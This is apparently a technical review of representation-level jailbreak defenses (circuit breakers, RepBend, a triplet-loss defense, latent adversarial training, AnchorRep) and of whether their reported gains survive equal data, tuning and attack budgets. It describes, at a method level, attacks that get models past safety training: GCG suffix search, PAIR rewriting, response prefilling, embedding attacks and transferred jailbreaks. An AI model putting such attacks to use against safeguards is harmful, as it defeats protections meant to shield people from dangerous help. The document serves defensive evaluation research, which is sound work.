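# Do Reported Gains from Representation-Level Jailbreak Defenses Survive Fair Comparison?

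## What the defenses claim to improve, and what a fair comparison holds equal

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse, such as writing malware or explaining how to make explosives. People keep finding ways around this training, such as role-play, translation into an obscure language, and strings of apparent gibberish generated by a search program. One response is a representation-level defense, which retrains the model so that its internal activations on a harmful request no longer lead to a harmful answer, instead of only correcting its output text.

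The earliest defense considered here is circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) followed with RepBend in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) then proposed a defense that uses the triplet loss, a training objective from face recognition. Each group reported that its defense allowed fewer successful jailbreaks than earlier methods. Whether these results show that the later methods are better depends on how the groups ran their comparisons.

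### Layers, representations and adapters

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It turns the tokens so far into vectors, the input embeddings, and sends these through a stack of layers. In the notation of Simko and colleagues:

$$h_0 = \mathrm{Emb}(y_{<t}), \qquad h_l = h_{l-1} + T_l(h_{l-1}), \qquad o = \mathrm{FFN}(h_L)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens so far, $T_l$ for the computation in layer $l$, $L$ for the last layer, and $o$ for the scores from which the model draws the next token. Each layer adds a vector to the one it receives. A token's representation at layer $l$ is its vector after that layer. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the two models used in most of the experiments, each have 32 layers and representations of 4,096 numbers.

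Attacks can be worded in endless ways, but Zou and colleagues argue that the representation behind a harmful answer does not depend on the attack used. If so, a defense that disrupts this representation should also work against attacks nobody has thought of yet. This is a hypothesis about how models work, and tests with new attacks can disprove it.

All three groups change the representations by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small dataset. They use low-rank adaptation, the method from *LoRA* (2021), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The model then uses $W + BA$ in place of a weight matrix $W$, where $B$ and $A$ are so thin that their product has a low rank $r$. Simko and colleagues set $r = 16$, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

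Adapters take fairly little compute to train. The slowest version of the triplet defense takes up to 12 hours on a single high-end GPU. A newer defense, from *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), takes 15 to 30 minutes. Attacking the finished model can take far more compute. One attack that Simko and colleagues ran needs two GPU-hours per harmful request, or 160 GPU-hours for the 80 requests they tried on each model. They say they stopped at 80 because of this compute requirement.

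### From a harmful request to a success rate

An evaluation starts with a single harmful request, called a behavior, such as asking for a script that secretly records keystrokes. An attack turns the behavior into a prompt. The model answers, and a judge, usually another language model, marks the answer as harmful or harmless. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of behaviors for which the attack got an answer marked harmful.

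Most papers on these defenses take their behaviors and their judge from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). It has 510 behaviors, 400 of them text-only, split into 100 for validation and 410 for testing, and its rules forbid tuning an attack or a defense on the test behaviors. The judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, counts a clear attempt at the behavior as a success even when the content is wrong, as with a keylogger that would not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety training from its competence. They also fixed answer length at 512 tokens, because they found that length alone could change the ASR by up to 30% under the cruder judges of earlier papers.

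The other common yardstick measures whether the answer would be of any use to the attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote and collected 313 forbidden prompts in six categories and score each answer by

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms are ratings rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with nothing specific or convincing in it, such as gibberish. This matters here because some of the defenses work by making the model incoherent. A small fine-tuned model can produce the same kind of score, and Simko and colleagues turn it into a yes-or-no verdict by drawing the line at 0.5.

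ASR also depends on the number of tries. If one try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ independent tries succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^k$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of a prompt that works 1% of the time, which has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Yet, as Luo and Han (2026) point out in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, "ASR" can refer to the average over all attempts, the share of behaviors elicited by any of N attempts, or the share elicited by any of several variants of an attack.

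Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. A "black-box" attacker can only send prompts and read replies. PAIR, for instance, has a second language model rewrite the request until the target model complies. Some services also let users write the opening words of the model's answer, which makes a refusal less likely. An attacker who has the weights can also run Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to search for a text suffix that makes it comply, typically over 500 steps. Embedding attacks, which also need the weights, adjust the input vectors $h_0$ directly, so they can use inputs that no text would produce. Zou and colleagues call this an unrealistically strong threat, which is fair for a model behind a company's interface but less fair for an open model, whose weights anyone can download.

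### Three claims that need different evidence

A defense paper can claim that the defended model is safer than the undefended one, that the new defense is better than a rival, or that the new loss function caused the improvement. It is easy to move from one claim to the next without noticing.

To show that circuit breakers are better than no defense, Zou and colleagues compared models before and after applying them. They report that the average ASR over ten test conditions fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. Simko and colleagues make all three claims in one paper. Under a strong variant of GCG, and with the HarmBench judge, the ASR on Llama 3 8B was 52.5% without a defense, 13.75% with circuit breakers, 11.25% with RepBend and 0% with the triplet defense. For circuit breakers and RepBend, they used the checkpoints (defended weights) that each method's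 developers had released. They then ran an ablation, retraining their own method with parts of the loss removed, and attributed part of the gain to the loss.

An invented example shows how far apart these claims can be. A team attacks each of the following models with the same 100 behaviors.

| Model | Successful attacks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Undefended model | 60 |
| Rival defense, released checkpoint | 20 |
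| New defense, best of 30 settings | 10 |
| Rival defense, retrained on the new data, best of 30 settings | 10 |
| New defense without its new loss term, best of 30 settings | 10 |

The new defense works, cutting successful attacks from 60 to 10. The retrained rival also reaches 10, so the new defense's apparent lead, which is all readers would see if the team published only the top three rows, came from the data and the tuning. The model without the new loss term reaches 10 as well, so nothing in the table supports crediting that term. If the retrained rival had stayed at 20, the new defense would have been better, but because of some other part of the recipe, such as the choice of layers.

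### What has to be equal

Testing the same model in the same way with and without a defense is enough to show that the defense improves it. Showing that the defense beats a rival, or why it works, requires much more.

Both methods should start from the same base model and train on the same data. Otherwise, a gain from better data could be mistaken for a gain from a better loss. The software around the model should also be the same, because changing it can shift the ASR by more than many of the gaps between rival defenses. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against one model, Llama 3.1 8B, under several reasonable set-ups. With a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on the chat template, numerical precision and token filtering. Without a system prompt, it was 47%.

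Most published comparisons use open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, chiefly Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Simko and colleagues call these two the standard baselines and chose them so that others could compare results directly. Wertheizer and colleagues use models of up to 14 billion parameters. These models are all small, so a ranking of defenses on them is mainly evidence about small models. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters, which is mildly encouraging but doesn't show that a ranking of representation-level defenses would hold for larger models.

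The tuning budget is the number of training configurations that a team tries, or the compute it spends, before settling on one. Every defense has settings to choose, such as the layers, the weights of the loss terms, the learning rate, and the number of steps. Authors know their own method best and have an incentive to keep tuning it. Running a full round of attacks on each configuration usually takes too much compute, so they often choose one using a test that takes less. Zou and colleagues, for instance, used a fixed set of ready-made attack prompts for HarmBench's validation behaviors.

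Attack effort must match too, and it can differ greatly even between attacks with the same name. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes through the model per prompt for GCG with default settings, while PAIR uses at most 60 attempts. They recommend fixing either the attack budget or the success rate and comparing the other. *Fair ASR* (2026) makes the same case for black-box attacks, whose ranking may reverse when all of them get the same number of calls to the target. Each defense should therefore face the same attacks, with the same number of steps and tries. If an attack is adapted to each defense, equal effort should go into each adaptation.

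The same judge should score all answers, though it can still make more mistakes on one defense's output than on another's. The defenses should also impair ordinary use about equally. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so a low ASR means little without the same model's rates of refused and garbled answers to harmless requests.

Finally, a fair comparison needs enough test cases. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 out of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Two defenses whose measured rates differ by a few points on a set of that size may therefore have the same true rate.

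To attribute a gain to the loss function, researchers have to hold all of this equal and change only the loss. Removing one term of the loss can shift the best values of the remaining settings, so an ablation that reuses the settings chosen for the full method favors the full method. Researchers should therefore tune the reduced version separately.

### Equal budgets or best results

"Equal tuning" can mean giving each method the same tuning budget or tuning each method until it performs its best. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two optimizers, algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Optimizer E has the better optimum, but only in a narrow range of settings. Optimizer F has a slightly worse optimum but does well in almost any setting. F is likely to win with a small tuning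 budget, and E with a large one.

The same can happen with defenses. Suppose defense E lowers the ASR to 5% in one setting out of 20 and leaves it at 30% in the rest, while defense F gives 10% in half of its settings and 15% in the other half. With one random setting each, the expected ASR is about 29% for E and 12.5% for F. With the best of ten random settings, it is about 20% for E and 10% for F. E has the lower expected ASR only when at least 32 settings are tried. Two papers could therefore rank the defenses in opposite orders if one used five settings per defense and the other used a hundred, even though both reported their results correctly.

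Which sense is right depends on the purpose. A company that can spend weeks protecting one important model cares about the best achievable result. Someone who has to defend a new model every month cares about the result achievable on a modest budget. Teja S and colleagues favor reporting the expected result at several budgets, which serves both. Researchers also have to choose the unit of the budget, since thirty runs take 15 GPU-hours for an adapter that trains in half an hour and 360 for one that trains in twelve hours.

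A released checkpoint settles neither question. It reflects the one setting its developers chose, using their data and aiming for the balance of safety and usefulness they wanted, and it doesn't show how many settings they tried. The alternative is for the later team to retrain the earlier method as a baseline. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) retrains six defenses, including circuit breakers, RepBend and the triplet method, on six model families. Those three methods draw their training data from the same collection, which addresses the difference in data, but tuning is equal only if the team also tried the same number of settings for each method.

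## How the main representation-level defenses work

Circuit breakers, RepBend and the triplet defense all start from two copies of the same model. One copy stays frozen as a reference, and the other gets trainable adapters. At every training step, both copies process the same texts, some harmless and some harmful, and the loss depends on the representation vectors they compute. Let $b$ and $b'$ be the representations of a harmless (benign) text in the frozen and the trained copy, and let $u$ and $u'$ be those of a harmful (unsafe) text. Training keeps $b'$ close to $b$ and moves $u'$ away from $u$.

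Much of the difference between the methods comes from which of two common measures they use to compare vectors. The Euclidean or L2 distance, $\lVert x-y\rVert$, is the length of the straight line between two vectors $x$ and $y$. Cosine similarity, $\cos(x,y) = x\cdot y/(\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert)$, depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

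### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests with answers, and dropped those that closely resembled HarmBench behaviors. Their harmless texts are ordinary conversations and innocent requests that sound dangerous. A plain harmful request puts a model with strong refusal training, such as Llama 3, into a refusing state, so training on it could damage the refusal without disrupting the harmful answer. For such models, the team therefore kept only the answers from the harmful examples and added refusals to the set of texts whose representations should not change.

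At step $t$ of $T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CB} = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\max\bigl(0,\cos(u,u')\bigr) + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\lVert b-b'\rVert$$

Training starts with nearly all the weight on the harmful texts and ends with weight $\alpha/2$ on each term, so the model is disrupted early and repaired later. The first term falls until $u'$ is at right angles to $u$. Once the cosine is zero or negative, the maximum is zero and the term no longer changes the model. Training takes 150 steps of 16 examples each, about 20 minutes on one GPU. The loss applies only at layers 10 and 20.

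This loss does not specify a target direction for $u'$. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the directions at right angles to $u$ span 4,095 dimensions, and the loss is equally low for all of them. The later layers then receive a vector unlike the one that used to produce the harmful answer, and the model tends to write nonsense. Zou and colleagues examined this in Llama 3 by forcing it to begin an answer with dangerous instructions. From layer 10 on, the cosines changed sharply while the model was still processing the forced words. The vectors also grew much longer, although the loss on harmful texts has no term for length.

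The team behind circuit breakers reported in June 2024 that the method cut compliance with harmful requests by an average of 87% on Mistral 7B and 90% on Llama 3 8B. These are the drops in average ASR given earlier, expressed as relative reductions. The team tested unmodified requests and nine attacks, and checked the HarmBench classifier's verdicts by hand. It argues that a harmful answer has the same representation whatever attack produced it. It also points out that a model writes an answer in many steps and an attacker has to keep control through all of them, so a defense has many chances to interrupt. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against circuit breakers with modified embedding attacks.

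Zou and colleagues also used the same training data to detect harmful answers instead of preventing them. They trained a small classifier on the activations behind each new token and replaced the answer with a refusal if any token looked harmful. Over five test conditions on Llama 3, the average ASR was 6.8% with this detector, 3.1% with circuit breakers, and 32.6% with neither. This was an easy test for the detector because the attacks had not been tuned to fool it. Still, the result suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from the ability to recognize harmful states, and that rewriting those states is only one way to use it.

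### RepBend

Yousefpour and colleagues took the idea for RepBend from activation steering, which changes a model's behavior while it runs by adding a vector to its activations. The vector is the difference between the activations for two kinds of text. RepBend instead uses such differences in a training loss.

Its data come from three public collections, with 10,000 examples from each: WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which contain harmful and harmless prompts, and UltraChat, which contains ordinary conversations. Many harmful requests appear twice, once with a refusal and once with a harmful answer from an uncensored model. The refused version counts as safe text, so $b$ here covers refusals as well as harmless conversations. The loss is

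$$\mathcal{L}_{RB} = \tfrac12\lVert b'-b\rVert - \alpha\lVert u'-u\rVert - \beta\, S + \gamma\, D_{KL}$$

The first two terms use L2 distance to hold the representations of safe texts in place and push those of harmful texts away. $S$ is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of new representations in a batch of harmful requests, some with harmful answers and some with refusals. $S$ has a minus sign in the loss, so training increases it and draws these representations into one cluster. This is meant to create a single "refusal-like" direction, so that the model refuses consistently instead of answering at random. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the trained copy's next-token probabilities have drifted from the frozen copy's on safe text, and is zero when they are identical.

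After the switch to L2 distance, the term $-\alpha\lVert u'-u\rVert$ has no minimum, because distance can grow without limit, whereas cosine similarity cannot fall below −1. Each further unit of distance lowers the loss by $\alpha$, however far the representation has already moved. The clustering term never exceeds $\beta$ in size, so it can't stop this. Only the two terms for safe text can limit the movement, and only to the extent that moving the harmful representations also moves the safe ones. If the adapters learn to move the harmful representations without moving the safe ones, the loss heads toward minus infinity.

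Simko and colleagues make this criticism and conclude that RepBend needs careful stopping and a delicate balance of settings. The RepBend paper reports training for 300 steps on Mistral and 450 on Llama 3, and acknowledges that the method is sometimes sensitive to the loss weights. The number of steps partly determines how far the harmful representations move, especially because the loss has no natural stopping point.

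The RepBend version of Llama 3 declined a request for a deceptive email. When forced to begin its response with a subject line from such an email, it continued with random, low-confidence tokens. The model thus refuses when it can and produces incoherent text when an attacker has already bypassed the refusal.

Yousefpour and colleagues report reducing ASR by up to 95%. The average over eight sets of attacks fell from 60.6% to 3.25% on Mistral 7B and from 34.0% to 3.13% on Llama 3 8B. The HarmBench classifier judged seven of the sets and GPT-4 judged the eighth. The 3.25% average is not directly comparable with the 9.8% that circuit breakers reached on Mistral in their own paper, because the two evaluations used different attacks. The undefended Mistral model averaged 60.6% in Yousefpour and colleagues' evaluation and 76.7% in the circuit breakers paper.

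"Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety" attributes RepBend's robustness to changing the model's internals, whereas some rival methods train only its output. One such rival is negative preference optimization, a method for making models forget. On Llama 3, its average attack success rate was 1.1% when attackers could only send prompts, but 26.5% under three attacks with deeper access. RepBend's averages were 3.0% and 3.3%, respectively. These results are consistent with the explanation, but the two methods' entire loss functions differ, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

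### The triplet defense

In face recognition, the triplet loss takes three items: an anchor $a$ (a photograph of someone), a positive $p$ (another photograph of the same person) and a negative $n$ (a photograph of somebody else). For a distance $d$ and a margin $m$,

$$\mathcal{L}_T = \max\bigl(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\bigr)$$

The loss is zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least $m$. It depends only on relative distances, which Simko and colleagues argue are more meaningful than absolute distances in a representation space.

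They use it twice. Let $\bar u'$ be the mean of the new harmful representations in the current batch. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{harm} = \max\bigl(0,\; d(u',\bar u') - d(u',u) + m_h\bigr)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{benign} = \max\bigl(0,\; d(b,b') - d(b',\bar u') + m_b\bigr)$$

and the full loss is $\alpha\mathcal{L}_{benign} + \beta\mathcal{L}_{harm} + \gamma D_{KL}$, with the same kind of KL term as in RepBend. The harmful loss draws each harmful representation toward the others and away from its old position. The benign loss keeps each harmless representation near its old position and away from the harmful cluster. Neither circuit breakers nor RepBend has a term that separates harmless from harmful representations directly, and the authors see this as the main thing their loss adds.

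The distance $d$ is an even mixture of L2 distance and cosine distance, $1-\cos(x,y)$, and the margins are $m_b = 500$ and $m_h = 1500$. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so whether a representation has met its margin depends almost entirely on the L2 distance. In practice, this makes the triplet defense closer to RepBend with a finite stopping point than the even mixture suggests.

This method has the same problem as circuit breakers, because plain harmful requests mostly produce refusing states in a model that already refuses them. Simko and colleagues offer a variant with a different remedy, which they call adversarial hard negative mining. A hard negative is an example that is easily confused with the other class, here a harmful representation that looks harmless. To produce these, they insert a small linear module at a random layer between 0 and 20 and train it to make the model give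 the harmful answer. The defense then uses the representations computed with the module in place as harmful examples. Every 30 steps they start a new module at another layer, and they keep training each module in between so that it stays effective as the model changes. About 30% of the harmful representations come from these attacks and the rest from unmodified text.

The paper's introduction reports two reductions in attack success rate (ASR) for Llama 3 8B: from 29% to 5% under embedding attacks, and from 14% to 0% under REINFORCE-GCG, the strong variant of GCG mentioned earlier. The starting figures are for circuit breakers, not the undefended model. The end figures are for two different versions of the new defense, so no single model achieved both. The version with hard negatives had an ASR of 5% on embedding attacks, according to the StrongREJECT classifier, and 3.75% on REINFORCE-GCG,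 according to the HarmBench judge. The version without hard negatives had ASRs of 12.2% on embedding attacks and 0% on REINFORCE-GCG under the same judges.

### One harmful point under three losses

A toy example in two dimensions shows how the losses differ. Suppose a harmful text's representation was $u = (4,0)$ in the original model and has moved to $u' = (4,3)$ partway through training. A second harmful text's representation is now $(0,5)$, so the mean of the two current representations is $(2,4)$.

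For circuit breakers, only the angle matters. The cosine between $u' = (4,3)$ and $(4,0)$ is 0.8, and the fastest way to lower it is to rotate $u'$ without changing its length. The push is initially along $(-0.6, 0.8)$. If $u'$ keeps following the push, it moves around a circle of radius 5 to $(0,5)$, where it is at 90 degrees to $(4,0)$ and the push ends.

RepBend's L2 term pushes the point straight up, directly away from $(4,0)$. With the published weights, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the clustering term tilts this direction only slightly, to $(-0.02, 1.00)$. Under the L2 term alone, the point would keep moving up past $(4,30)$, and the angle would approach 90 degrees without reaching it.

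With plain L2 distance and a margin of 4, the triplet defense gives a harmful loss of $2.24 - 3 + 4 = 3.24$, because the point is 2.24 from the mean and 3 from its old position. If the mean stays fixed, the loss pushes the point along $(-0.53, 0.85)$, which combines the directions away from the old position and toward the cluster mean. At $(2,5)$, for example, the point would be 1 from the mean and 5.39 from its old position, and the loss would be zero because the difference exceeds the margin.

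| Position of $u'$ | Circuit breakers, $\max(0,\cos)$ | RepBend, L2 term only | Triplet, harmful loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3), current position | 0.80 | −1.5 | 3.24 |
| (0, 5) | 0 | −3.2 | 0 |
| (2, 5) | 0.37 | −2.7 | 0 |
| (4, 30) | 0.13 | −15 | 0.08 |

A representation can thus be far from its old position by one measure and still fairly close by another. The triplet loss would no longer move the point at $(2,5)$, but circuit breakers would keep rotating it. In a real model, training can't move one point at a time because all texts share the same weights. Each push on a harmful representation also disturbs harmless ones, so every method needs terms that hold the harmless ones in place.

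### How the losses are related

Simko and colleagues trace circuit breakers back to a contrastive loss that Raia Hadsell, Sumit Chopra and Yann LeCun published in 2006. Contrastive losses bring similar items together and drive dissimilar ones apart. In the form in which Simko and colleagues write it, the loss for a pair $x_1, x_2$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-Y)\,\tfrac12\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2 + Y\,\tfrac12\max\bigl(0,\; m-d(x_1,x_2)\bigr)$$

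where $Y$ is 0 for pairs that belong together and 1 for pairs that don't. Now let the pair be the same text's representation in the frozen and the trained copy, and let $Y$ mark whether the text is harmful. For a harmless text, the loss is $\tfrac12\lVert b-b'\rVert^2$. For a harmful one, choose the margin $m=1$ and the cosine distance $d = 1-\cos$:

$$\tfrac12\max\bigl(0,\;1-(1-\cos(u,u'))\bigr) = \tfrac12\max\bigl(0,\cos(u,u')\bigr)$$

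Those are the two terms of the circuit-breaker loss, up to their weights, with the small difference that Zou and colleagues use the distance for harmless texts instead of its square.

Both earlier defenses also follow from the triplet loss if each of its four distances can be a different function. With $p$ and $n$ as the positive and the negative, the general form is

$$\alpha\max\bigl(0,\; d_1(b,b') - d_2(b',n) + m_b\bigr) + \beta\max\bigl(0,\; d_3(u',p) - d_4(u',u) + m_h\bigr)$$

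Circuit breakers are the case where $d_2$, $d_3$ and $m_b$ are zero, $d_1$ is the squared L2 distance, $d_4$ is the cosine distance, and $m_h = 1$. The harmless part is then $\lVert b-b'\rVert^2$, and the harmful part is $\max(0,\cos(u,u'))$, by the same cancellation as above.

For RepBend without its KL term, set $d_2$ and $m_b$ to zero again and let $d_1$ be the L2 distance. In the harmful part, $d_3$ is the cosine distance to the cluster's mean and $d_4$ the L2 distance. With RepBend's own weights written out, this gives

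$$\max\bigl(0,\; \beta\, d_{\cos}(u',\bar u') - \alpha\lVert u'-u\rVert + m_h\bigr)$$

(The last line of the published proof reverses the signs of the two distances.) If $m_h is large enough to keep the expression in brackets positive, the maximum has no effect, and $m_h$ is a constant that does not influence training. The loss then reduces to RepBend's push and clustering terms. This also explains the divergence, because RepBend is a triplet loss with an infinite margin, which no distance can satisfy.

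The clustering terms match less closely than the proof implies. RepBend averages the cosine over pairs of representations, whereas the triplet form compares each representation with their mean. For $n$ representations scaled to length 1, with a mean of length $q$, the average cosine over pairs is $(nq^2-1)/(n-1)$, and the average cosine distance from the mean is $1-q$. Both improve as $q$ grows, so they favor the same arrangements, but their gradients generally differ in size.

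The triplet defense is not necessarily the safest of the three. A more general loss can do at least as well as its special cases only if someone finds the right settings, and the triplet loss has more settings to choose: four distances, two margins and three weights. It could therefore gain more than the simpler losses from a large tuning budget. The published methods also differ in many ways besides the loss.

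| | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harmful texts | Uncensored model | WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak | WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak |
| Layers with a push on harmful texts | 10 and 20 | 20 to last | 20 to last |
| Training steps | 150 | 300 (Mistral) or 450 (Llama 3) | 1,100 |
| Push on harmful texts ends | At a right angle | Never | At the margin |
| KL term | No | Yes | Yes |

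Simko and colleagues adapted RepBend's training pipeline for their triplet method, so the two methods are closer to each other than either is to circuit breakers. Testing the circuit-breaker checkpoint against the triplet checkpoint measures the combined effect of all the differences listed in the table.

### Adversarial training inside the model

Two other defenses from 2024 also work on representations but don't move them toward a target position. They adapt adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks until it resists them. Training on real jailbreak prompts is slow, so these defenses disturb the activations directly, which is much faster.

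Latent adversarial training, in the version of Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternates between an attacker and a defender. Let $f$ be the part of the model that turns a prompt $x$ into activations and $g$ the part that turns activations into an answer. The attacker looks for a small disturbance $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer $\tilde y$ likely, and the defender then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the refusal $y$ anyway:

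$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\bigl(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\bigr) \qquad\text{then}\qquad \min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}\bigl(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\bigr)$$

A cap on the length of $\delta$ keeps the attacker from destroying the activations. On Llama 2 7B, the attacker disturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, and only at the prompt tokens. The rationale is that ordinary fine-tuning tends to hide harmful abilities without removing them, and that activations encode more abstract features than words do. Training against disturbed activations should therefore affect the internal processes that produce the harmful behavior.

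Sheshadri and colleagues mainly compare their method with R2D2, which trains against real GCG suffixes. On Llama 2, their method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. On Llama 3 8B, the ASR under GCG fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, as judged by GPT-4o under the StrongREJECT rubric. But refusal training alone brought it down to 3.9%, and the final model also had adversarial training on its input embeddings, so latent adversarial training accounts for at most part of the remaining drop of three percentage points.

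Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replace the search for a disturbance with a formula. They take the mean activation on harmful prompts and subtract the mean activation on harmless ones. The result is a single direction, the refusal feature, along which the model distinguishes the two. If $\hat r$ is this direction scaled to length 1, they change each harmful prompt's activation $h$ to

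$$h - \hat r\hat r^{\top}h + \bar r_{harmless}$$

This replaces the component of $h$ along the refusal feature with its average value for harmless prompts. The prompt then looks harmless along that direction, but the model is trained to refuse it anyway. Because the refusal feature is a difference of two averages, it can be recomputed for every batch.

Their reason is that very different jailbreaks have the same effect inside the model. On three models, they compared activations before and after successful attacks by GCG, PAIR, a genetic algorithm and human-written templates. All four shifted the activations in roughly the opposite direction to the refusal feature. When the team restored the feature to its usual value for harmful prompts, the attacks largely stopped working, according to the HarmBench classifier. This intervention is better evidence for a mechanism than a lower ASR after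 training would be, because it changes only the refusal feature and not the weights. Yu and colleagues report that their training made all three models considerably more robust to a range of attacks, with much less computation than earlier adversarial training.

### AnchorRep

The newest of these defenses addresses a narrower threat, in which an attacker who can't see inside a company's model optimizes a jailbreak on an open model and hopes it transfers. Wertheizer and colleagues try to prevent this by making the defended model's representations of harmful prompts unlike those of a second, frozen model, called the anchor.

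Vectors from two different models can't be compared directly, because their dimensions may differ in number and have unrelated meanings. The authors therefore use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares patterns of similarity. Each model reads the same $N$ prompts, and for each model an $N$ by $N$ matrix $K$ records how similar every pair of prompts looks to it. After centering the matrices,

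$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K_1,K_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K_1,K_1)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K_2,K_2)}}$$

where HSIC is a measure of how strongly two such matrices are related. CKA is 1 if both models arrange the prompts in the same pattern and close to 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. Training lowers it at the middle layer.

Used alone, a push strong enough to stop attacks also ruins ordinary answers, so four other terms are added. One aligns harmful prompts with a refusal direction, one keeps activations near their original values (with five times the weight for harmless prompts), and one is a KL term. The fourth, optional for models that already refuse well, trains directly on written refusals. The harmful training set contains only 30 prompts. The CKA push was also set separately for each model to cover either harmful prompts only or other prompts too, so "repelling harmful representations"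 describes the general idea but doesn't fit every trained model equally well.

When AnchorRep works, the model often writes a fluent answer with no usable content, such as a description of a device that does not exist, rather than refusing or producing gibberish. The AnchorRep paper calls this hollow compliance.

AnchorRep's main result is an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 1.1% on each of five models, for 2,000 GCG prompts optimized on 20 source models. The largest drop was on Mistral, from 36% to 1.1%. WildGuard, a model trained to spot harmful content, judged whether attacks succeeded, and apparent successes were checked by hand. These results are for transferred attacks, so they aren't comparable with results for attacks optimized on the defended model itself. Against attacks of that second kind, AnchorRep lowered the ASR in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model, but embedding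 attacks still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two 14-billion-parameter models.

Wertheizer and colleagues attribute the gain to geometry that models share. Within a model family, attacks did transfer more often between models with more similar representations, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Across families the correlation was −0.34, so attacks transferred somewhat less often between more similar models. The anchors in the reported results all come from other families, so the method depends on the explanation where it is weakest. In the paper's ablation on Mistral, transfer stayed at 0% even without the CKA term, though the model refused many more harmless requests.

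## What equal tuning did to reported gains in metric learning and adversarial training

Tuning can lower a defense's reported attack success rate (ASR) even if the new loss adds nothing, because a team that tries several settings keeps the ones that work best. Researchers have measured how large this effect can be in two older fields: metric learning, where the contrastive and triplet losses come from, and the adversarial training of image classifiers.

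### How extra trials create a gain

Suppose a team tries $k$ settings at random and keeps the best score. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that a single random setting scores at most $v$. The best of $k$ scores is at most $v$ only if all of them are, which has probability $F(v)^k$. For scores between 0 and 1, the expected best score is therefore

$$E[V_k^*] = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - F(v)^k\bigr)\,dv$$

Suppose two identical methods have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $F(v) = v$. The integral is then $k/(k+1)$, so the expected best score is 0.5 after one trial and 20/21, or about 0.95, after 20. A team that tried its own method 20 times and the other, identical method once would report a large improvement.

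The same arithmetic applies to defenses, except that a lower ASR is better. If a defense's settings give ASRs spread evenly between 5% and 25%, then on average one random setting gives 15% and the best of 20 gives about 6%.

The expected gain from one more trial is the difference between two of these integrals:

$$E[V_{k+1}^*] - E[V_k^*] = \int_0^1 F(v)^k\,\bigl(1-F(v)\bigr)\,dv$$

In the example, trial $k+1$ adds $1/((k+1)(k+2))$, so the second trial adds 0.17 and the twenty-first adds 0.002. Ten trials would have brought the neglected method to 0.91, so a baseline may not need exactly the same budget for a roughly fair test. This doesn't hold when good settings are rare, because large gains can still come after many trials.

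In practice nobody knows $F$. *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning* (2022) estimates the gain from the next trial by using the results of the $k$ trials so far in place of $F$, and gives an error bound of $6\sqrt{\log k/k}$. With natural logarithms, the bound stays above 1, the largest possible gain, until $k$ reaches about 190, so it guarantees nothing for a team that has tried 20 or 50 settings.

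In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) use the same substitution to draw a curve of the expected best score at every budget up to the number of trials actually run, which takes no extra training. They ran 50 trials each of two text classifiers, a simple logistic regression and a neural network. The logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the neural network did for larger ones. In another experiment, they compared three ways of feeding words to a classifier. One was best for budgets under two hours, another for budgets between about six hours and a day, and the third for larger budgets, such as ten days.

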